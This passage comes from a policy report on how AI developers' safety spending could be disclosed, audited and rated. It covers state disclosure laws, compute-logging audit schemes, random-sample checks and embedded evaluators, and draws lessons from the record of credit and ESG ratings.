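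A stock market listing removes some of these problems, because a listed company has to report its cash, debt and most important contracts. It can still black out sensitive terms in those contracts.

### What the law makes developers publish

Several laws now require large AI developers to publish safety documents, but money hardly appears in them.

| Rule | What large developers must do | Does it reach safety budgets? |
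|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model, and tell the state about serious incidents | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours | No |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Meet similar duties, and have an independent audit every year from 2028 | Apparently not |
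| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025 | If they sign it, assess and limit severe risks and report to the EU's AI Office | In part, but without a published amount |
| US securities rules | If listed, publish audited accounts and anything important to investors | Only if safety spending counts as important to investors |

Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, points out that Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 after opposing an earlier, stronger bill. SB 53 doesn't require a safety budget, but it could make one enforceable. A large developer has to follow its own published framework and can be fined up to $1 million for each violation. If its framework included a minimum level of safety spending, spending less would break the law. The developer could still change the framework, but it would have to publish the new version and its reasons within 30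 days. A $1 million fine wouldn't deter a developer of Anthropic's size from cutting its safety budget, but having to explain the cut publicly might.

New York's RAISE Act applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The Illinois law is the first state law to require annual independent audits of such developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). If those auditors check whether a developer follows its framework, they would have to examine spending only where the framework mentions it.

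The EU code comes closest to covering resources. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter agree to give the people responsible for managing severe risks appropriate staff, money and compute, but the code doesn't quantify "appropriate". The companies report to the AI Office, and the public gets at most a summary. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused in July 2025.

US securities rules require a listed company to report its research and development costs, but not to divide them by purpose. From the 2027 financial year, companies will also have to show how much of their main expenses goes to items such as staff pay, but this won't separate safety researchers' pay from that of other staff. Companies must also report any significant expense that their top decision-maker regularly sees in the results for a business segment. Safety spending could come under this rule if Anthropic's management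 tracked it that way, but management could avoid disclosing it by not doing so.

Whether a company must disclose something to investors depends largely on whether a reasonable investor would consider it important. Safety compute was about 2% of Anthropic's operating expenses in the third quarter, according to the July estimates, and a company could easily argue that 2% is too small to matter. That argument is weaker for a company that tells investors that safety is central to its purpose and that a serious failure could ruin the company.

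### The case for secrecy

Developers have real reasons to keep some of this information private. If a company disclosed that safety teams used 60,000 chips and that this was 6% of its research compute, rivals could work out that it had a million chips for research, and perhaps estimate the size of its next model. A detailed breakdown could also help attackers, since low spending on monitoring a system would suggest that it was poorly guarded. A low figure might look bad for a company that does cheap but effective research, and competitors might learn from it how little they could spend without standing out.

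Most of these objections are to publishing details, and a developer could instead publish one total for the year, after a delay of several months, without giving the number of chips or naming any projects. Anthropic would struggle to argue that such a total is too sensitive, since it has already published a percentage for one week and, Wang and Soni report, has promised to disclose more about how it uses AI to develop new models. Anthropic also names its main computing suppliers in its S-1 and gives the minimum it will pay several of them. Rivals can probably learn more about its plans from that than they would from a safety budget.

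The security argument is stronger, but SB 53 already addresses it. A developer can remove trade secrets and security details from the documents it publishes if it describes the kind of information it removed, gives its reasons and keeps the full version for five years. The same approach could let a developer withhold what it spends on protecting model weights while still publishing the total.

Developers' fear of looking bad is harder to address while disclosure is voluntary. When Anthropic published its 6% figure, several news outlets misreported it, while competitors that published nothing had no figure to criticise. The risk of disclosing first would mostly disappear if all developers had to report on the same day and use the same definition.

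## How could a developer's safety spending be verified?

Even if every developer published a safety share under the same definition, each would calculate it from its own records, and outsiders usually can't check such figures from public documents. *From Claim to Check* examined 61 public claims by 12 AI developers and found that only 21% were directly verifiable, mainly because of ambiguous wording, incomplete methods or missing access.

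An auditor who could see a developer's internal records could verify its safety spending much better than one who couldn't. The auditor could tell fairly reliably how much compute each project used, but would still have to judge which projects were safety work. None of the outside evaluators now working with Anthropic and OpenAI has announced an audit of this kind.

### From job records to a published share

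On 17 November 2026, Dean and Larsen published a four-step plan for auditing compute. They designed it to verify that companies had slowed the development of more capable AI, but much of it would also work for verifying a safety share.

First, a company logs every job that runs on its chips. For a research job, the log records who owns it, the type of chip, the time, the code and data, and any AI agent that started it. For a job that serves customers, the log shows which model ran, how much text it processed and whether the results feed into training.

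Second, the company converts all chip-hours into a common unit, such as hours on an Nvidia H100, and uses AI and people to classify the jobs. Work that makes AI more capable counts as capability research even if it also improves safety.

The conversion rate between chip types can considerably change safety's share of compute. Suppose safety teams use 1,000 hours on H100s while capability teams use 5,000 hours on newer chips. Safety's share is 9.1% if one newer chip counts as two H100s, and 4.8% if it counts as four.

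Third, the company publishes the results, perhaps every two weeks, with its conversion ratios, its methods and an estimate of the error. It also describes a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that it classed as something other than capability research. Fourth, an outside auditor verifies the disclosure.

The table shows Dean and Larsen's example of a company that hasn't slowed down.

| Use | Share of all compute |
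|---|---|
| Capability research | 64% |
| Serving customers, without training on the results | 19% |
| Serving customers, then training on the results | 2% |
| Idle chips | 7% |
| Classifiers that look for misuse | 4% |
| Other research | 4% |

Readers could calculate several safety shares from these figures. "Other research" is 4% of all compute but 5.9% of research compute, which is close to Anthropic's reported 6%. Adding the misuse classifiers raises safety's share of all compute to 8%. A rater would also need to break down "other research", because some of it, such as a study of how customers use the product, may have little to do with safety.

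### Why relabelling matters more than hidden compute

Dean and Larsen identify seven ways to attack their method. They worry particularly about companies using compute outside the audited system and misclassifying capability research. Both can happen without anyone lying, because staff who need a better number tend to settle doubtful cases in their own favour.

Hiding compute and mislabelling it affect a safety share very differently. Suppose a developer reports 100 units of research compute, including 6 for safety. If it also rented 10 units elsewhere for capability research and left them out, the true safety share would be 6 out of 110, or 5.5%. If it hid nothing but 1 of the 6 safety units was really capability research, the true share would be 5%. Relabelling one unit therefore inflates the share more than hiding ten. In a slowdown, hiding ten units would be ten times as serious as relabelling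 one, because the auditor would be measuring total capability research.

Dean and Larsen recommend that companies state explicitly that they are doing neither, and publish the statement somewhere false reporting is punished. They would start by using the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, then move the figures into financial disclosures or another channel with real legal liability. They expect chief executives and boards would then check the numbers more carefully. They accept that executives might still lie, or staff might conspire without the leadership knowing.

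A developer could also raise its reported safety share by changing what it counts as safety work. For example, it might report that 6% of its research compute goes to safety, and spend another 10% on work that helps safety and capability equally. If it began counting half of that work as safety, its reported share would rise to 11% with no change in the research. The best protection would be to require the developer to recalculate its earlier figures under the new definition, as companies generally must when they change an accounting method.

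In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project, which wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, proposes that the government require developers to spend a minimum share of their compute on research whose code and results they publish. This is meant to largely avoid the problem of deciding which research counts as safety work, because a company that used the compute for capability research would pay the full cost and share the benefits with its competitors. The minimum could start at about 5%, low enough to be tolerable even if companies spent all of it on capability research, and later rise to about 25%.

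Publishing safety work would make auditing much easier, since the auditor would mostly check that the work was public and any redactions were justified. But researchers might avoid using the company's best models and code for fear of leaking them, which would make some of the safety research less useful. AI Futures Project would let auditors approve exceptions. For a rating, a developer could report published and unpublished safety work separately, and the rater could trust the published part more.

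### What an error of 6% would mean

Dean and Larsen don't think their basic method is robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to cheat. They argue that extra auditing measures could limit the error to about 6% even then. Their summary of the estimate doesn't specify what the 6% is a percentage of, which matters a great deal when measuring the share that goes to safety.

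If the 6% margin of error means six percentage points of all compute, a developer that reported spending 6% of its compute on safety could be spending anywhere from zero to 12%. If it means 6% of the reported figure, the true share would be between about 5.6% and 6.4%.

An error of six percentage points would be acceptable when verifying a slowdown. In Dean and Larsen's example, capability research falls from 66% to 20% of compute. Even if the true figure were 26%, the company would clearly have slowed down.

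The same six-percentage-point error would make Anthropic's safety figure almost meaningless. The company reported using 6% of its research compute for safety, which is only about 3.6% of all its compute if research takes 60% of the total. The error would be larger than the entire safety share. A rater should ask auditors to estimate the error in the safety figure itself, because an accurate breakdown of total compute could still contain a very inaccurate safety share.

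### How auditors check costs elsewhere

Tax authorities face a similar problem when companies claim credits for research. To get the US research credit, a company must show that it was trying to resolve a technical uncertainty through experiments, and must keep records that support the claim. In 2023 a federal appeals court denied the credit to the owner of a shipyard that had estimated how much of its employees' work was experimental but couldn't document the estimate.

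Legal definitions and penalties don't prevent all misreporting. Britain's tax authority examined about 500 randomly chosen claims for research tax relief by smaller companies for 2020–21, and estimated that error and fraud made up about a quarter of the scheme's cost. If a quarter of an AI developer's reported safety compute were wrong, a reported 6% share would really be 4.5%. Developers might do better, since they would classify far fewer projects than a tax authority, but no company has much experience of classifying safety work.

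Auditors of American charities check the split between program and overhead costs in the yearly audit. They compare a sample of costs with payroll records and invoices. They also check that the charity uses a reasonable method to divide shared costs, such as allocating rent by floor area, and applies it consistently. But auditors give an opinion on the accounts as a whole, so they may accept an error that is small relative to total spending but large relative to one category. An auditor checking a developer's safety spending would need to set a much lower limit for errors in that category.

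Charities that spend federal grants must base the pay they charge to a grant on records of the work people actually did. Budget estimates made in advance aren't enough on their own. AI developers could follow the same rule by recording a project's purpose when it starts and correcting the record if the project changes. An auditor should be suspicious of a project that was relabeled as safety work just before the reporting deadline.

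### Can an auditor trust the logs?

Computers can record chip-hours automatically, and these records should be more reliable than a researcher's memory of how she spent her week. But the developer controls the computers. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) explains that even advanced chips such as the H100 have no built-in way to seal usage records, so whoever controls the machine can reset or forge its counters.

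The simplest way to check the total is to compare the logs with suppliers' bills. An auditor could see whether Anthropic's logged chip-hours match the chip-hours it paid Google and Amazon for. A large gap would suggest missing records. Google owns much of its computing capacity, so checking Google DeepMind would require other evidence, such as records of chip purchases and electricity use.

Researchers are also working on technical checks. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes a way to show that no undeclared jobs ran on a group of connected chips. The method doesn't check whether the declared jobs complied with any rules, so it would help an auditor find hidden compute but wouldn't reveal that a "safety" project was really capability research.

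A rating probably doesn't need tamper-proof hardware. AI Futures Project thinks auditors inside companies, backed by government enforcement, should be enough for domestic regulation, because companies are unlikely to tamper physically with their own data centres. Mislabelling a project as safety work would take much less effort than tampering and raise the reported safety share more, so auditors should spend most of their time checking how projects are classified.

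### What access outsiders have now

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei proposed that leading developers admit "embedded evaluators", outsiders with continuing access to internal systems, much as employees have. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* describes this as the first step of his plan to slow AI development. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same.

Anthropic has made more progress. On 15 October it announced that six employees of METR, a nonprofit that assesses advanced AI, had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that they still can't access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public.

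These terms would probably allow METR to examine compute records, although Anthropic might redact details that revealed a model's design. METR's November report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research was published with its analysis of possible bottlenecks redacted, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. A safety share would be easier to publish than that analysis because it is a single percentage, but readers might not see all the evidence behind it.

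METR has been willing to criticise Anthropic's evidence. METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report in May and found that part of it didn't adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model, and METR objected to the survey's small sample and the framing of its questions. A survey asking researchers how much of their work was safety work could have the same problems, so an auditor should prefer job records.

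Anthropic has also named Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, as an evaluator and will pay for its work. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, or $200 million a year. Anthropic's safety compute alone was probably worth more than $200 million in a single quarter last summer, so the company could meet this target without spending anything extra. An auditor could confirm that Anthropic had spent the $1 billion, but a rater should give it little credit for that.

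OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. On 16 November it signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, mostly to evaluate how its models behave and whether its tests and monitoring work. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. A check on promised compute would be part of such a review.

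The publication rules could also make it harder to report a shortage of compute. Apollo can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI's staff unless the company formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If a researcher told Apollo that her team had been refused chips, as members of the superalignment team reportedly were, Apollo would need to find the records or ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could tell readers so.

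### How much assurance an audit gives

Auditors can check a safety figure in two ways. They can review how the developer carried out its own assessment and whether the evidence supports the conclusion, which the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls a "confirmatory assessment". For Anthropic's 6%, that would mean checking whether the company had applied its own rules correctly to the week in July. Auditors could also classify that week's jobs from scratch, which would take longer but be less likely to repeat the company's mistakes.

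Both approaches are limited by how much access the auditor has. AI Futures Project distinguishes several levels of access, and the table applies them to a safety share.

| Auditor's access | What the auditor could check |
|---|---|
| Public information | Whether the published figures are consistent |
| Answers to a set of questions | How the developer defines and counts safety work |
| Employee-level access to systems | Job records, code and project documents |
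| A place inside the company | Whether daily practice matches those records |
| Direct measurement of compute | Whether the records leave out any jobs |

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI assurance levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, to show readers how much confidence an audit deserves. The lowest level is a time-limited audit of particular systems. The highest involves continuous checks designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. The paper recommends AAL-1 as a baseline for developers of leading models and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones.

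A rating should publish the level of assurance beside the safety share. A 6% figure from a company that had opened its job records to an auditor would deserve more trust than an unchecked figure of 10%. The audits that Illinois will require may not provide this assurance, since they may not cover spending.

### A minimal audit

A fairly cheap audit could use the random sample in Dean and Larsen's plan. The auditor would pick 30 chip-hours at random from all those the developer had labelled as safety work, then examine the project that used each one. Large projects would be more likely to be picked because they use more chip-hours.

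If a fraction *f* of the safety compute is wrongly labelled, the chance that all 30 picks miss it is (1 − *f*)³⁰. The table gives the chance of finding at least one wrongly labelled project, assuming the auditor recognises it.

| Safety compute that is wrongly labelled | Chance of finding at least one case |
|---|---|
| 1% | 26% |
| 5% | 79% |
| 10% | 96% |
| 20% | 99.9% |

If all 30 picks turn out to be real safety work, the auditor could say with 95% confidence that less than about 9.5% of the safety compute was wrongly labelled. A reported share of 6% should then be at least 5.4%. This is far more precise than an error of six percentage points, and it requires no special hardware.

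The estimate is less precise when the sample contains errors. If 6 of the 30 picks were wrongly labelled, the best estimate would be that 20% of the safety compute was mislabelled, with a 95% range of about 8% to 39%. The true safety share could then be between 3.7% and 5.5%. The auditor would have good grounds to reject the reported 6%, but would need a larger sample to produce an accurate figure.

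These calculations depend on the auditor's judgment. If she missed half of the mislabelled projects she examined, her chance of catching a 10% error would fall from 96% to 79%. She would be likely to make such mistakes if she relied on a short description written by the company, so she would need to read the code and results and interview the researchers. Two auditors could classify the same projects separately, and how often they disagreed would show how much the safety share depended on opinion.

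The sample can't detect compute that the developer left out of its logs. It also can't detect safety work that the developer labelled as capability research, because the auditor draws only from the safety projects. A second sample from the capability projects would help, but 30 picks would be too few. If 1% of capability compute was really safety work, that could add nearly a percentage point to the safety share, and a sample of 30 would miss it about three times in four. Checking the labels also doesn't show whether the research was any good.

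Staff time would limit how often anyone could examine a sample of projects. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, who argued that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". If each project took two days to examine, a sample of 30 would occupy METR's six people at Anthropic for two working weeks. Repeating this every two weeks, as Dean and Larsen's reporting schedule might require, would leave them no time to investigate anything else. One unannounced sample each quarter, drawn from the whole three months, would take less than a sixth of their time.

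## Can ratings be trusted, and do they change what companies do?

Credit ratings rank borrowers well on average, but they tend to favour the companies that pay for them, especially when a lot of money depends on the grade. Raters of social and environmental conduct often disagree about the same company. Both kinds of rating can influence the companies they cover, though probably less than early studies suggested. There is hardly any evidence that a safety grade has changed how an AI developer works.

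### How paying for a rating can raise it

A company that pays for its rating can switch to a more generous agency. It can also ask several agencies for a preliminary opinion and hire only the one that offers the best grade. This practice, called rating shopping, inflates published grades even if every agency is honest. Suppose a company deserves BB+, and each of three agencies has a one in four chance of mistakenly giving it BBB-. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one offers BBB- is 1 − 0.75³, or 58%.

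Moody's began charging issuers for ratings in 1970, while S&P charged investors until 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) uses this difference to compare the two payment models. Before 1974, Moody's gave higher ratings than S&P to the same bonds. After S&P began charging issuers, its ratings rose to match Moody's. They rose only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a good rating.

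Higher grades aren't necessarily less accurate, since a paying client may share information that the public doesn't have. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) studied the same period and found that agencies paid by issuers became better at predicting defaults than agencies paid by investors. *Non-rating Revenue and Conflicts of Interest* (Becker and Baghai, 2018) used Indian data from 2010 to 2015 and found that an agency rated a company 0.3 notches higher, on average, if the company also bought other services from it, such as consulting. These clients defaulted much more often than other companies with the same grade, which suggests that the agencies were favoring them rather than drawing on better information.

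Some loans charge a higher interest rate if the borrower's credit rating falls, so a downgrade costs the agency's client money. Herpfer and Maturana (2025), in *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?*, found that agencies were about 26% less likely to downgrade a company in a given quarter when the cost of a downgrade was one standard deviation higher. When agencies did downgrade, they took longer to do it. The pattern held when commodity prices collapsed, a shock that the affected companies could hardly have hidden from the agencies.

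Anthropic's $15 billion credit line works this way. The median downgrade in Herpfer and Maturana's sample would have cost the borrower $520,000 a year. If Anthropic borrowed the full amount, each one-notch downgrade between A and BBB- would cost it about $19 million a year on average, or 36 times as much. Its incentive to press the agencies for leniency would grow in proportion, though the agencies wouldn't necessarily become that much more lenient.

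### Mortgage ratings before 2008

In the years before the financial crisis, credit rating agencies got a large and growing share of their business from a few investment banks. The three biggest agencies' combined revenue rose from less than $3 billion in 2002 to more than $6 billion in 2007, according to a 2010 statement from the US Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee. Most of the increase came from rating complex products such as mortgage securities.

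One such product was the collateralised debt obligation, or CDO, which pooled bonds and divided the income from them into slices. Investors in the AAA slice were paid first. Griffin and Tang (2009), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, examined 916 CDOs and compared the share of each that one agency rated AAA with the share justified by the agency's own model. The approved share was larger in 84% of cases, by an average of 12 percentage points. Among the CDOs with the smallest AAA shares under the model, the agency approved an average of 69%, compared with 43% under the model. CDOs with larger gaps between the two shares later had more downgrades.

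Competition between agencies seems to have made this worse. Griffin, Nickerson and Tang's *Rating Shopping or Catering?* (2013) found that AAA slices rated by both Moody's and S&P were more likely to default than those rated by only one. If the only problem had been issuers shopping for the most favorable rating, slices with two AAA ratings should have been less likely to default. The two agencies often made different assumptions about a CDO, yet usually approved AAA slices of the same size, which suggests that each adjusted its results to match its rival's.

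Mortgage ratings had some value. Ashcraft, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Vickery, in *MBS ratings and the mortgage credit boom*, found that riskier pools of loans received fewer high ratings. But rating standards slipped between early 2005 and mid-2007, when the market was at its peak.

Moody's later downgraded 83% of the $869 billion of mortgage securities it had rated AAA in 2006, according to HuffPost's *FCIC Testimony*. But a downgrade is not itself a loss, and Ospina and Uhlig calculated that AAA mortgage securities issued between 2006 and 2008 without a government guarantee had lost only about 2.3% by the end of 2013, according to NBER's *Evaluating the Role of Credit Ratings in the 2008 Crisis* (2018). They found that ratings of A or below were much more inflated. Securities with those ratings were a small part of the market, but banks packed many of them into CDOs and obtained AAA ratings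 for most of what the CDOs issued. That helps explain why AAA CDOs collapsed while AAA mortgage securities held up fairly well.

### What the reforms changed

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 made it easier to punish agencies for inaccurate ratings. It also required federal regulators to remove credit ratings from many of their own rules, because those rules had created demand for high grades regardless of their quality. S&P later paid $1.375 billion to settle claims by the federal government and several states over its pre-crisis ratings, and Moody's paid almost $864 million.

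The threat of punishment may have made rating agencies more cautious rather than more accurate. Dimitrov, Tang and Palia (2014), in *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings*, found that corporate bonds were more likely to get a junk rating after the act, with other factors held constant. They also found many more "false warnings", but they counted every junk-rated bond that didn't default within a year as one, and hardly any BB bonds default that soon. Investors' reactions are better evidence. A downgrade reduced a bond's price by about 1.02% before the act but only 0.65% after it, so investors seem to have learned less from downgrades.

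By contrast, *The Impact of Dodd-Frank on Credit Ratings and Bond Yields* (2018) found that S&P's ratings of US states became higher and more stable, with fewer downgrades. The recovery from the recession could explain part of this change.

Neither reform ended the conflict of interest. Herpfer and Maturana found that agencies were just as reluctant to make costly downgrades after the settlements as before. Inside Mortgage Finance reported that in 2014 the rating agency Morningstar said rating shopping was "alive and well". Critics now see the same problem in private credit, where companies borrow directly from investment funds and insurers. *The Rating Reforms Needed to Tackle Private Credit's Vulnerabilities* (Segram, 2026) cites research suggesting that privately rated bonds run into trouble twice as often as public bonds with the same grade. KBRA's BB+ rating for Anthropic was unpublished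 until the press obtained it, but BB+ is a junk rating, so it is not an obvious case of inflation.

### The pressure over Anthropic and OpenAI

According to GlobalCapital, the *Financial Times* reported in September 2026 that Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs were lobbying the rating agencies to give Anthropic and OpenAI investment-grade ratings once they listed. *OpenAI与Anthropic游说标普争取BBB-评级*, by 鲍, adds that the banks wanted BBB-, the grade S&P had just given Oracle. Oracle had earned more than $20 billion in annual operating profit before S&P downgraded it to that grade, whereas the AI developers were losing money.

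Borrowers' advisers routinely argue for a better grade, so lobbying isn't evidence of misconduct. But these advisers have a large financial interest in the result. Morgan Stanley led the banks that provided Anthropic's credit line and is helping to arrange the senior debt in Anthropic's $63 billion chip deal, The Business Times reports. Goldman Sachs is a partner in a $1.5 billion joint venture with Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ships ten financial-services agents and pulls Moody's inside Claude*.

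The lobbying had produced no published rating by late November. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's $900 billion AI spending plan raises junk bond fears* (2026) reports that forecasters expected Anthropic to reach investment grade by the end of 2026, until its amended S-1 revealed the size of its commitments. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic's Potential Bond Issues May Be Rated Junk Despite $1.1 Trillion Valuation*, Dario Amodei has said only that the company hopes to earn an investment-grade rating in the future.

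Moody's also has a commercial relationship with the companies it may rate. Since May 2026, customers have been able to use its ratings, research and company data inside Claude. *Anthropic partnership* describes the service but doesn't say whether either company pays the other. Moody's also offers its data through OpenAI and Microsoft, so it doesn't depend on Anthropic alone. The Indian study is a reason for concern, but the companies it covered bought services from their rater, whereas Anthropic helps Moody's reach customers.

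Anthropic is also a potential competitor. Shares in rating agencies fell sharply after Anthropic released new analytics tools, according to The DESK's *Ratings & Analysis*. An agency might therefore want to please Anthropic as a distributor or treat it harshly as a rival. Moody's could reduce suspicion of either bias by publishing the terms of the partnership with any rating it gives the company.

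S&P's president told Congress in 2008 that the Securities and Exchange Commission had found no evidence of S&P compromising its standards to please issuers. Rating agencies have also blamed their mistakes on the complexity of mortgage products. Herpfer and Maturana's results weaken that argument because they concern ordinary company loans, which are much simpler.

The credit rating agencies' recent conduct gives more reason to trust them. S&P cut Oracle's rating even though Oracle needed to borrow heavily. Its analysts wrote in September that AI spending kept rising faster than they expected and that financing was becoming less transparent, according to Semafor. In October S&P's head of digital infrastructure, Mark Habib, acknowledged that the agency couldn't see all the AI-related obligations of the largest technology companies. UA.News' *S&P warns of possible undisclosed AI obligations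 of tech giants* reports that he saw no gap between S&P's ratings and the market's view of risk large enough to require changes. SpaceX may be an exception, since 鲍 notes that its bonds traded at wider spreads than its ratings implied.

### Why raters disagree

Credit agencies at least agree on what they are trying to predict. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six agencies' ratings of companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) conduct. The correlation between two agencies' ratings, which is 1 if they move exactly together and 0 if they are unrelated, ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54. The correlation between Moody's and S&P's credit ratings is above 0.9.

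The researchers sorted 709 indicators into 64 common categories to find the sources of the disagreement. The last column of the table applies the three sources they found to a rating of safety funding.

| Source of disagreement | Share of the divergence | How two safety raters could differ |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement: judging the same topic with different data | 56% | One counts safety papers and the other counts compute |
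| Scope: covering different topics | 38% | Only one considers whether the developer can afford its plans |
| Weights: giving topics different importance | 6% | One counts commitment twice as heavily as capacity |

If safety ratings follow the same pattern, agreeing on how to measure each item would reduce raters' disagreement more than agreeing on weights, which would have little effect. The invented developer's safety share was 3%, 8% or 13%, depending on how it counted shared training costs, so raters using the same accounts and weights could give it three very different grades.

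Berg and colleagues also found a "rater effect", in which an agency that gave a company a high score in one category tended to give it high scores in others. A safety rater who admired Anthropic's published research might give the company the benefit of the doubt on its safety budget. Having a different person score each topic, without seeing the other scores, would reduce this risk.

More disclosure may not make raters agree. Christensen, Serafeim and Sikochi (2022), in *Why Is Corporate Virtue in the Eye of the Beholder?*, found that agencies disagreed more about companies that disclosed more about their ESG conduct. Extra information gives raters more to interpret. A default can show which credit rater was right, but ESG ratings have no equivalent event.

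### Do companies respond to grades?

Los Angeles County began putting hygiene grades in restaurant windows in 1998. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) compared the county with the rest of California before and after the change. Inspection scores rose, customers became more sensitive to hygiene, and hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20%. The study became a standard argument for public grades.

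Illness probably fell because a salmonella outbreak ended, not because of the grades. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) used better data and found that the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit Southern California shortly before the grades appeared. The same apparent benefit showed up in other Southern California counties that hadn't changed their grading. Higher inspection scores don't prove that restaurants became cleaner either, since inspectors may become more generous when a few points decide whether a restaurant can display an A.

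Evidence from environmental ratings is also mixed. In the early 2000s the rating agency KLD began rating many more companies. Chatterji and Toffel (2010), in *How Firms Respond to Being Rated*, followed the toxic emissions of several hundred companies and found that those with poor first ratings improved more than the rest. The improvement came mainly from companies that were in heavily regulated industries or could cut emissions cheaply. Some of it may have happened without the ratings, because a company that gets a bad rating after an unusually bad year is likely to do better the next year.

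*The Economic Impact of ESG Ratings* (Berg, Heeb and Kölbel, 2022) found a more limited response to changes in MSCI's ratings. Sustainable investment funds reduced their holdings in downgraded companies, and share prices fell over time. But the companies didn't significantly change their capital spending, and they changed only their governance practices. This suggests that a low safety grade might lead a developer to publish a policy or create a board committee, but probably not to move a billion dollars of compute to safety research.

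Among AI ratings, the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores disclosure, drew the clearest response from companies. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) asked developers to submit reports for its second edition. Developers disclosed previously unpublished information on an average of 16.6 indicators each, and the average score rose from 37 to 58 out of 100. The request and the prospect of a score evidently led developers to disclose more, though not necessarily to make their models safer. The 2025 edition isn't comparable enough with the second to show whether the improvement lasted.

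No AI developer appears to have said publicly that it changed a safety practice because of a grade. Changes that follow a grade are hard to attribute to it, because new laws, incidents and competitors' decisions also affect the companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all weakened promises to pause development despite the attention of raters. A poor grade may also discourage cooperation. xAI stopped answering the AI Safety Index's survey after getting a D, although there is no evidence that the grade was the reason.

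A rater could learn more by announcing some new indicators a year before scoring them. If developers improved on those indicators but not on similar ones the rater had kept secret, the rating would be a likely cause. With only nine or so companies, the result would still be uncertain.

### Giving a rating force

A safety grade would matter more if a developer lost money or customers because of a bad one. But Herpfer and Maturana's findings suggest that higher stakes would also put more pressure on the rater.

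**Loan margins.** The interest rate on a sustainability-linked loan rises or falls, often by only a few hundredths of a percentage point, depending on whether the borrower meets environmental or social targets. A penalty of 0.05 points on a fully drawn $15 billion loan would cost Anthropic $7.5 million a year. Its safety compute was probably worth at least $1.2 billion a year at last summer's rate, so cutting it by 1% would save more than the penalty. Borrowers also negotiate the targets and can ask for easy ones.

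An insurer that pays for harm caused by AI has a financial reason to want accurate grades, and can charge careless developers more. But if a policy pays at most $1 billion, the insurer loses the same amount whether a disaster costs $2 billion or $200 billion. Insurers also invest heavily in AI infrastructure, so an insurer could lose money on a developer's debt if it pushed the developer too hard. *Insurers are funding AI infrastructure* (Lucas, 2026) reports that US insurance regulators have started to question whether the credit ratings on data-centre debt are sound.

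Governments could refuse to buy from developers rated below a minimum grade. They would sometimes have to accept worse or more expensive products, and may not want to. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. That same week the AI Safety Index gave the four companies grades from C+ to D.

**Legal duties.** A law could require a minimum grade before a developer releases a new model. This would create the strongest incentive, but it would also make the rater an unofficial regulator and concentrate pressure around the passing grade. Indian rating agencies favoured their consulting clients especially near thresholds such as BBB-. A milder law could require every developer to obtain and display a grade, with no minimum. Ratings can also matter without legal force. *The Value of Ratings* (Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt, 2024) found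 that bond yields moved when John Moody sold his first bond ratings in a book in 1909, even though no regulation mentioned the ratings.

### Who should pay the rater?

Douglas Lucas argues in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings* (2023) that, contrary to what critics expect, ratings would not automatically become more accurate if issuers stopped paying for them. An agency with a guaranteed income has less reason to flatter its clients, but it may also have less reason to do careful work. The table compares the main options.

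| Who pays | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | The rater gets access to private information | The developer can shop for a lenient rater |
| Users, such as investors and customers | The rater depends on people who need accurate grades | Non-payers can copy the grades, and investors may dislike downgrades of bonds they own |
| All developers, through a compulsory levy | No single developer can withdraw its money | Politicians can cut the levy, or the industry can lobby them to do so |
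| Philanthropists | Everyone can read the grades for free | Donors may have strong views or financial ties, and can leave |
| Developers, with an independent body choosing the rater | Developers can't shop for a grade | Someone has to decide which raters qualify |

Car insurers have made a version of the user-pays model work. They benefit directly from fewer injuries, and they fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which crash-tests new cars and publishes the results. When the institute introduced a tougher test in 2012, most of the first luxury cars it tested did badly, and manufacturers redesigned later models. The institute can buy a car without the maker's permission, but an organization rating AI developers' safety funding would need to see their private accounts, so it couldn't be as independent of the companies it rated.

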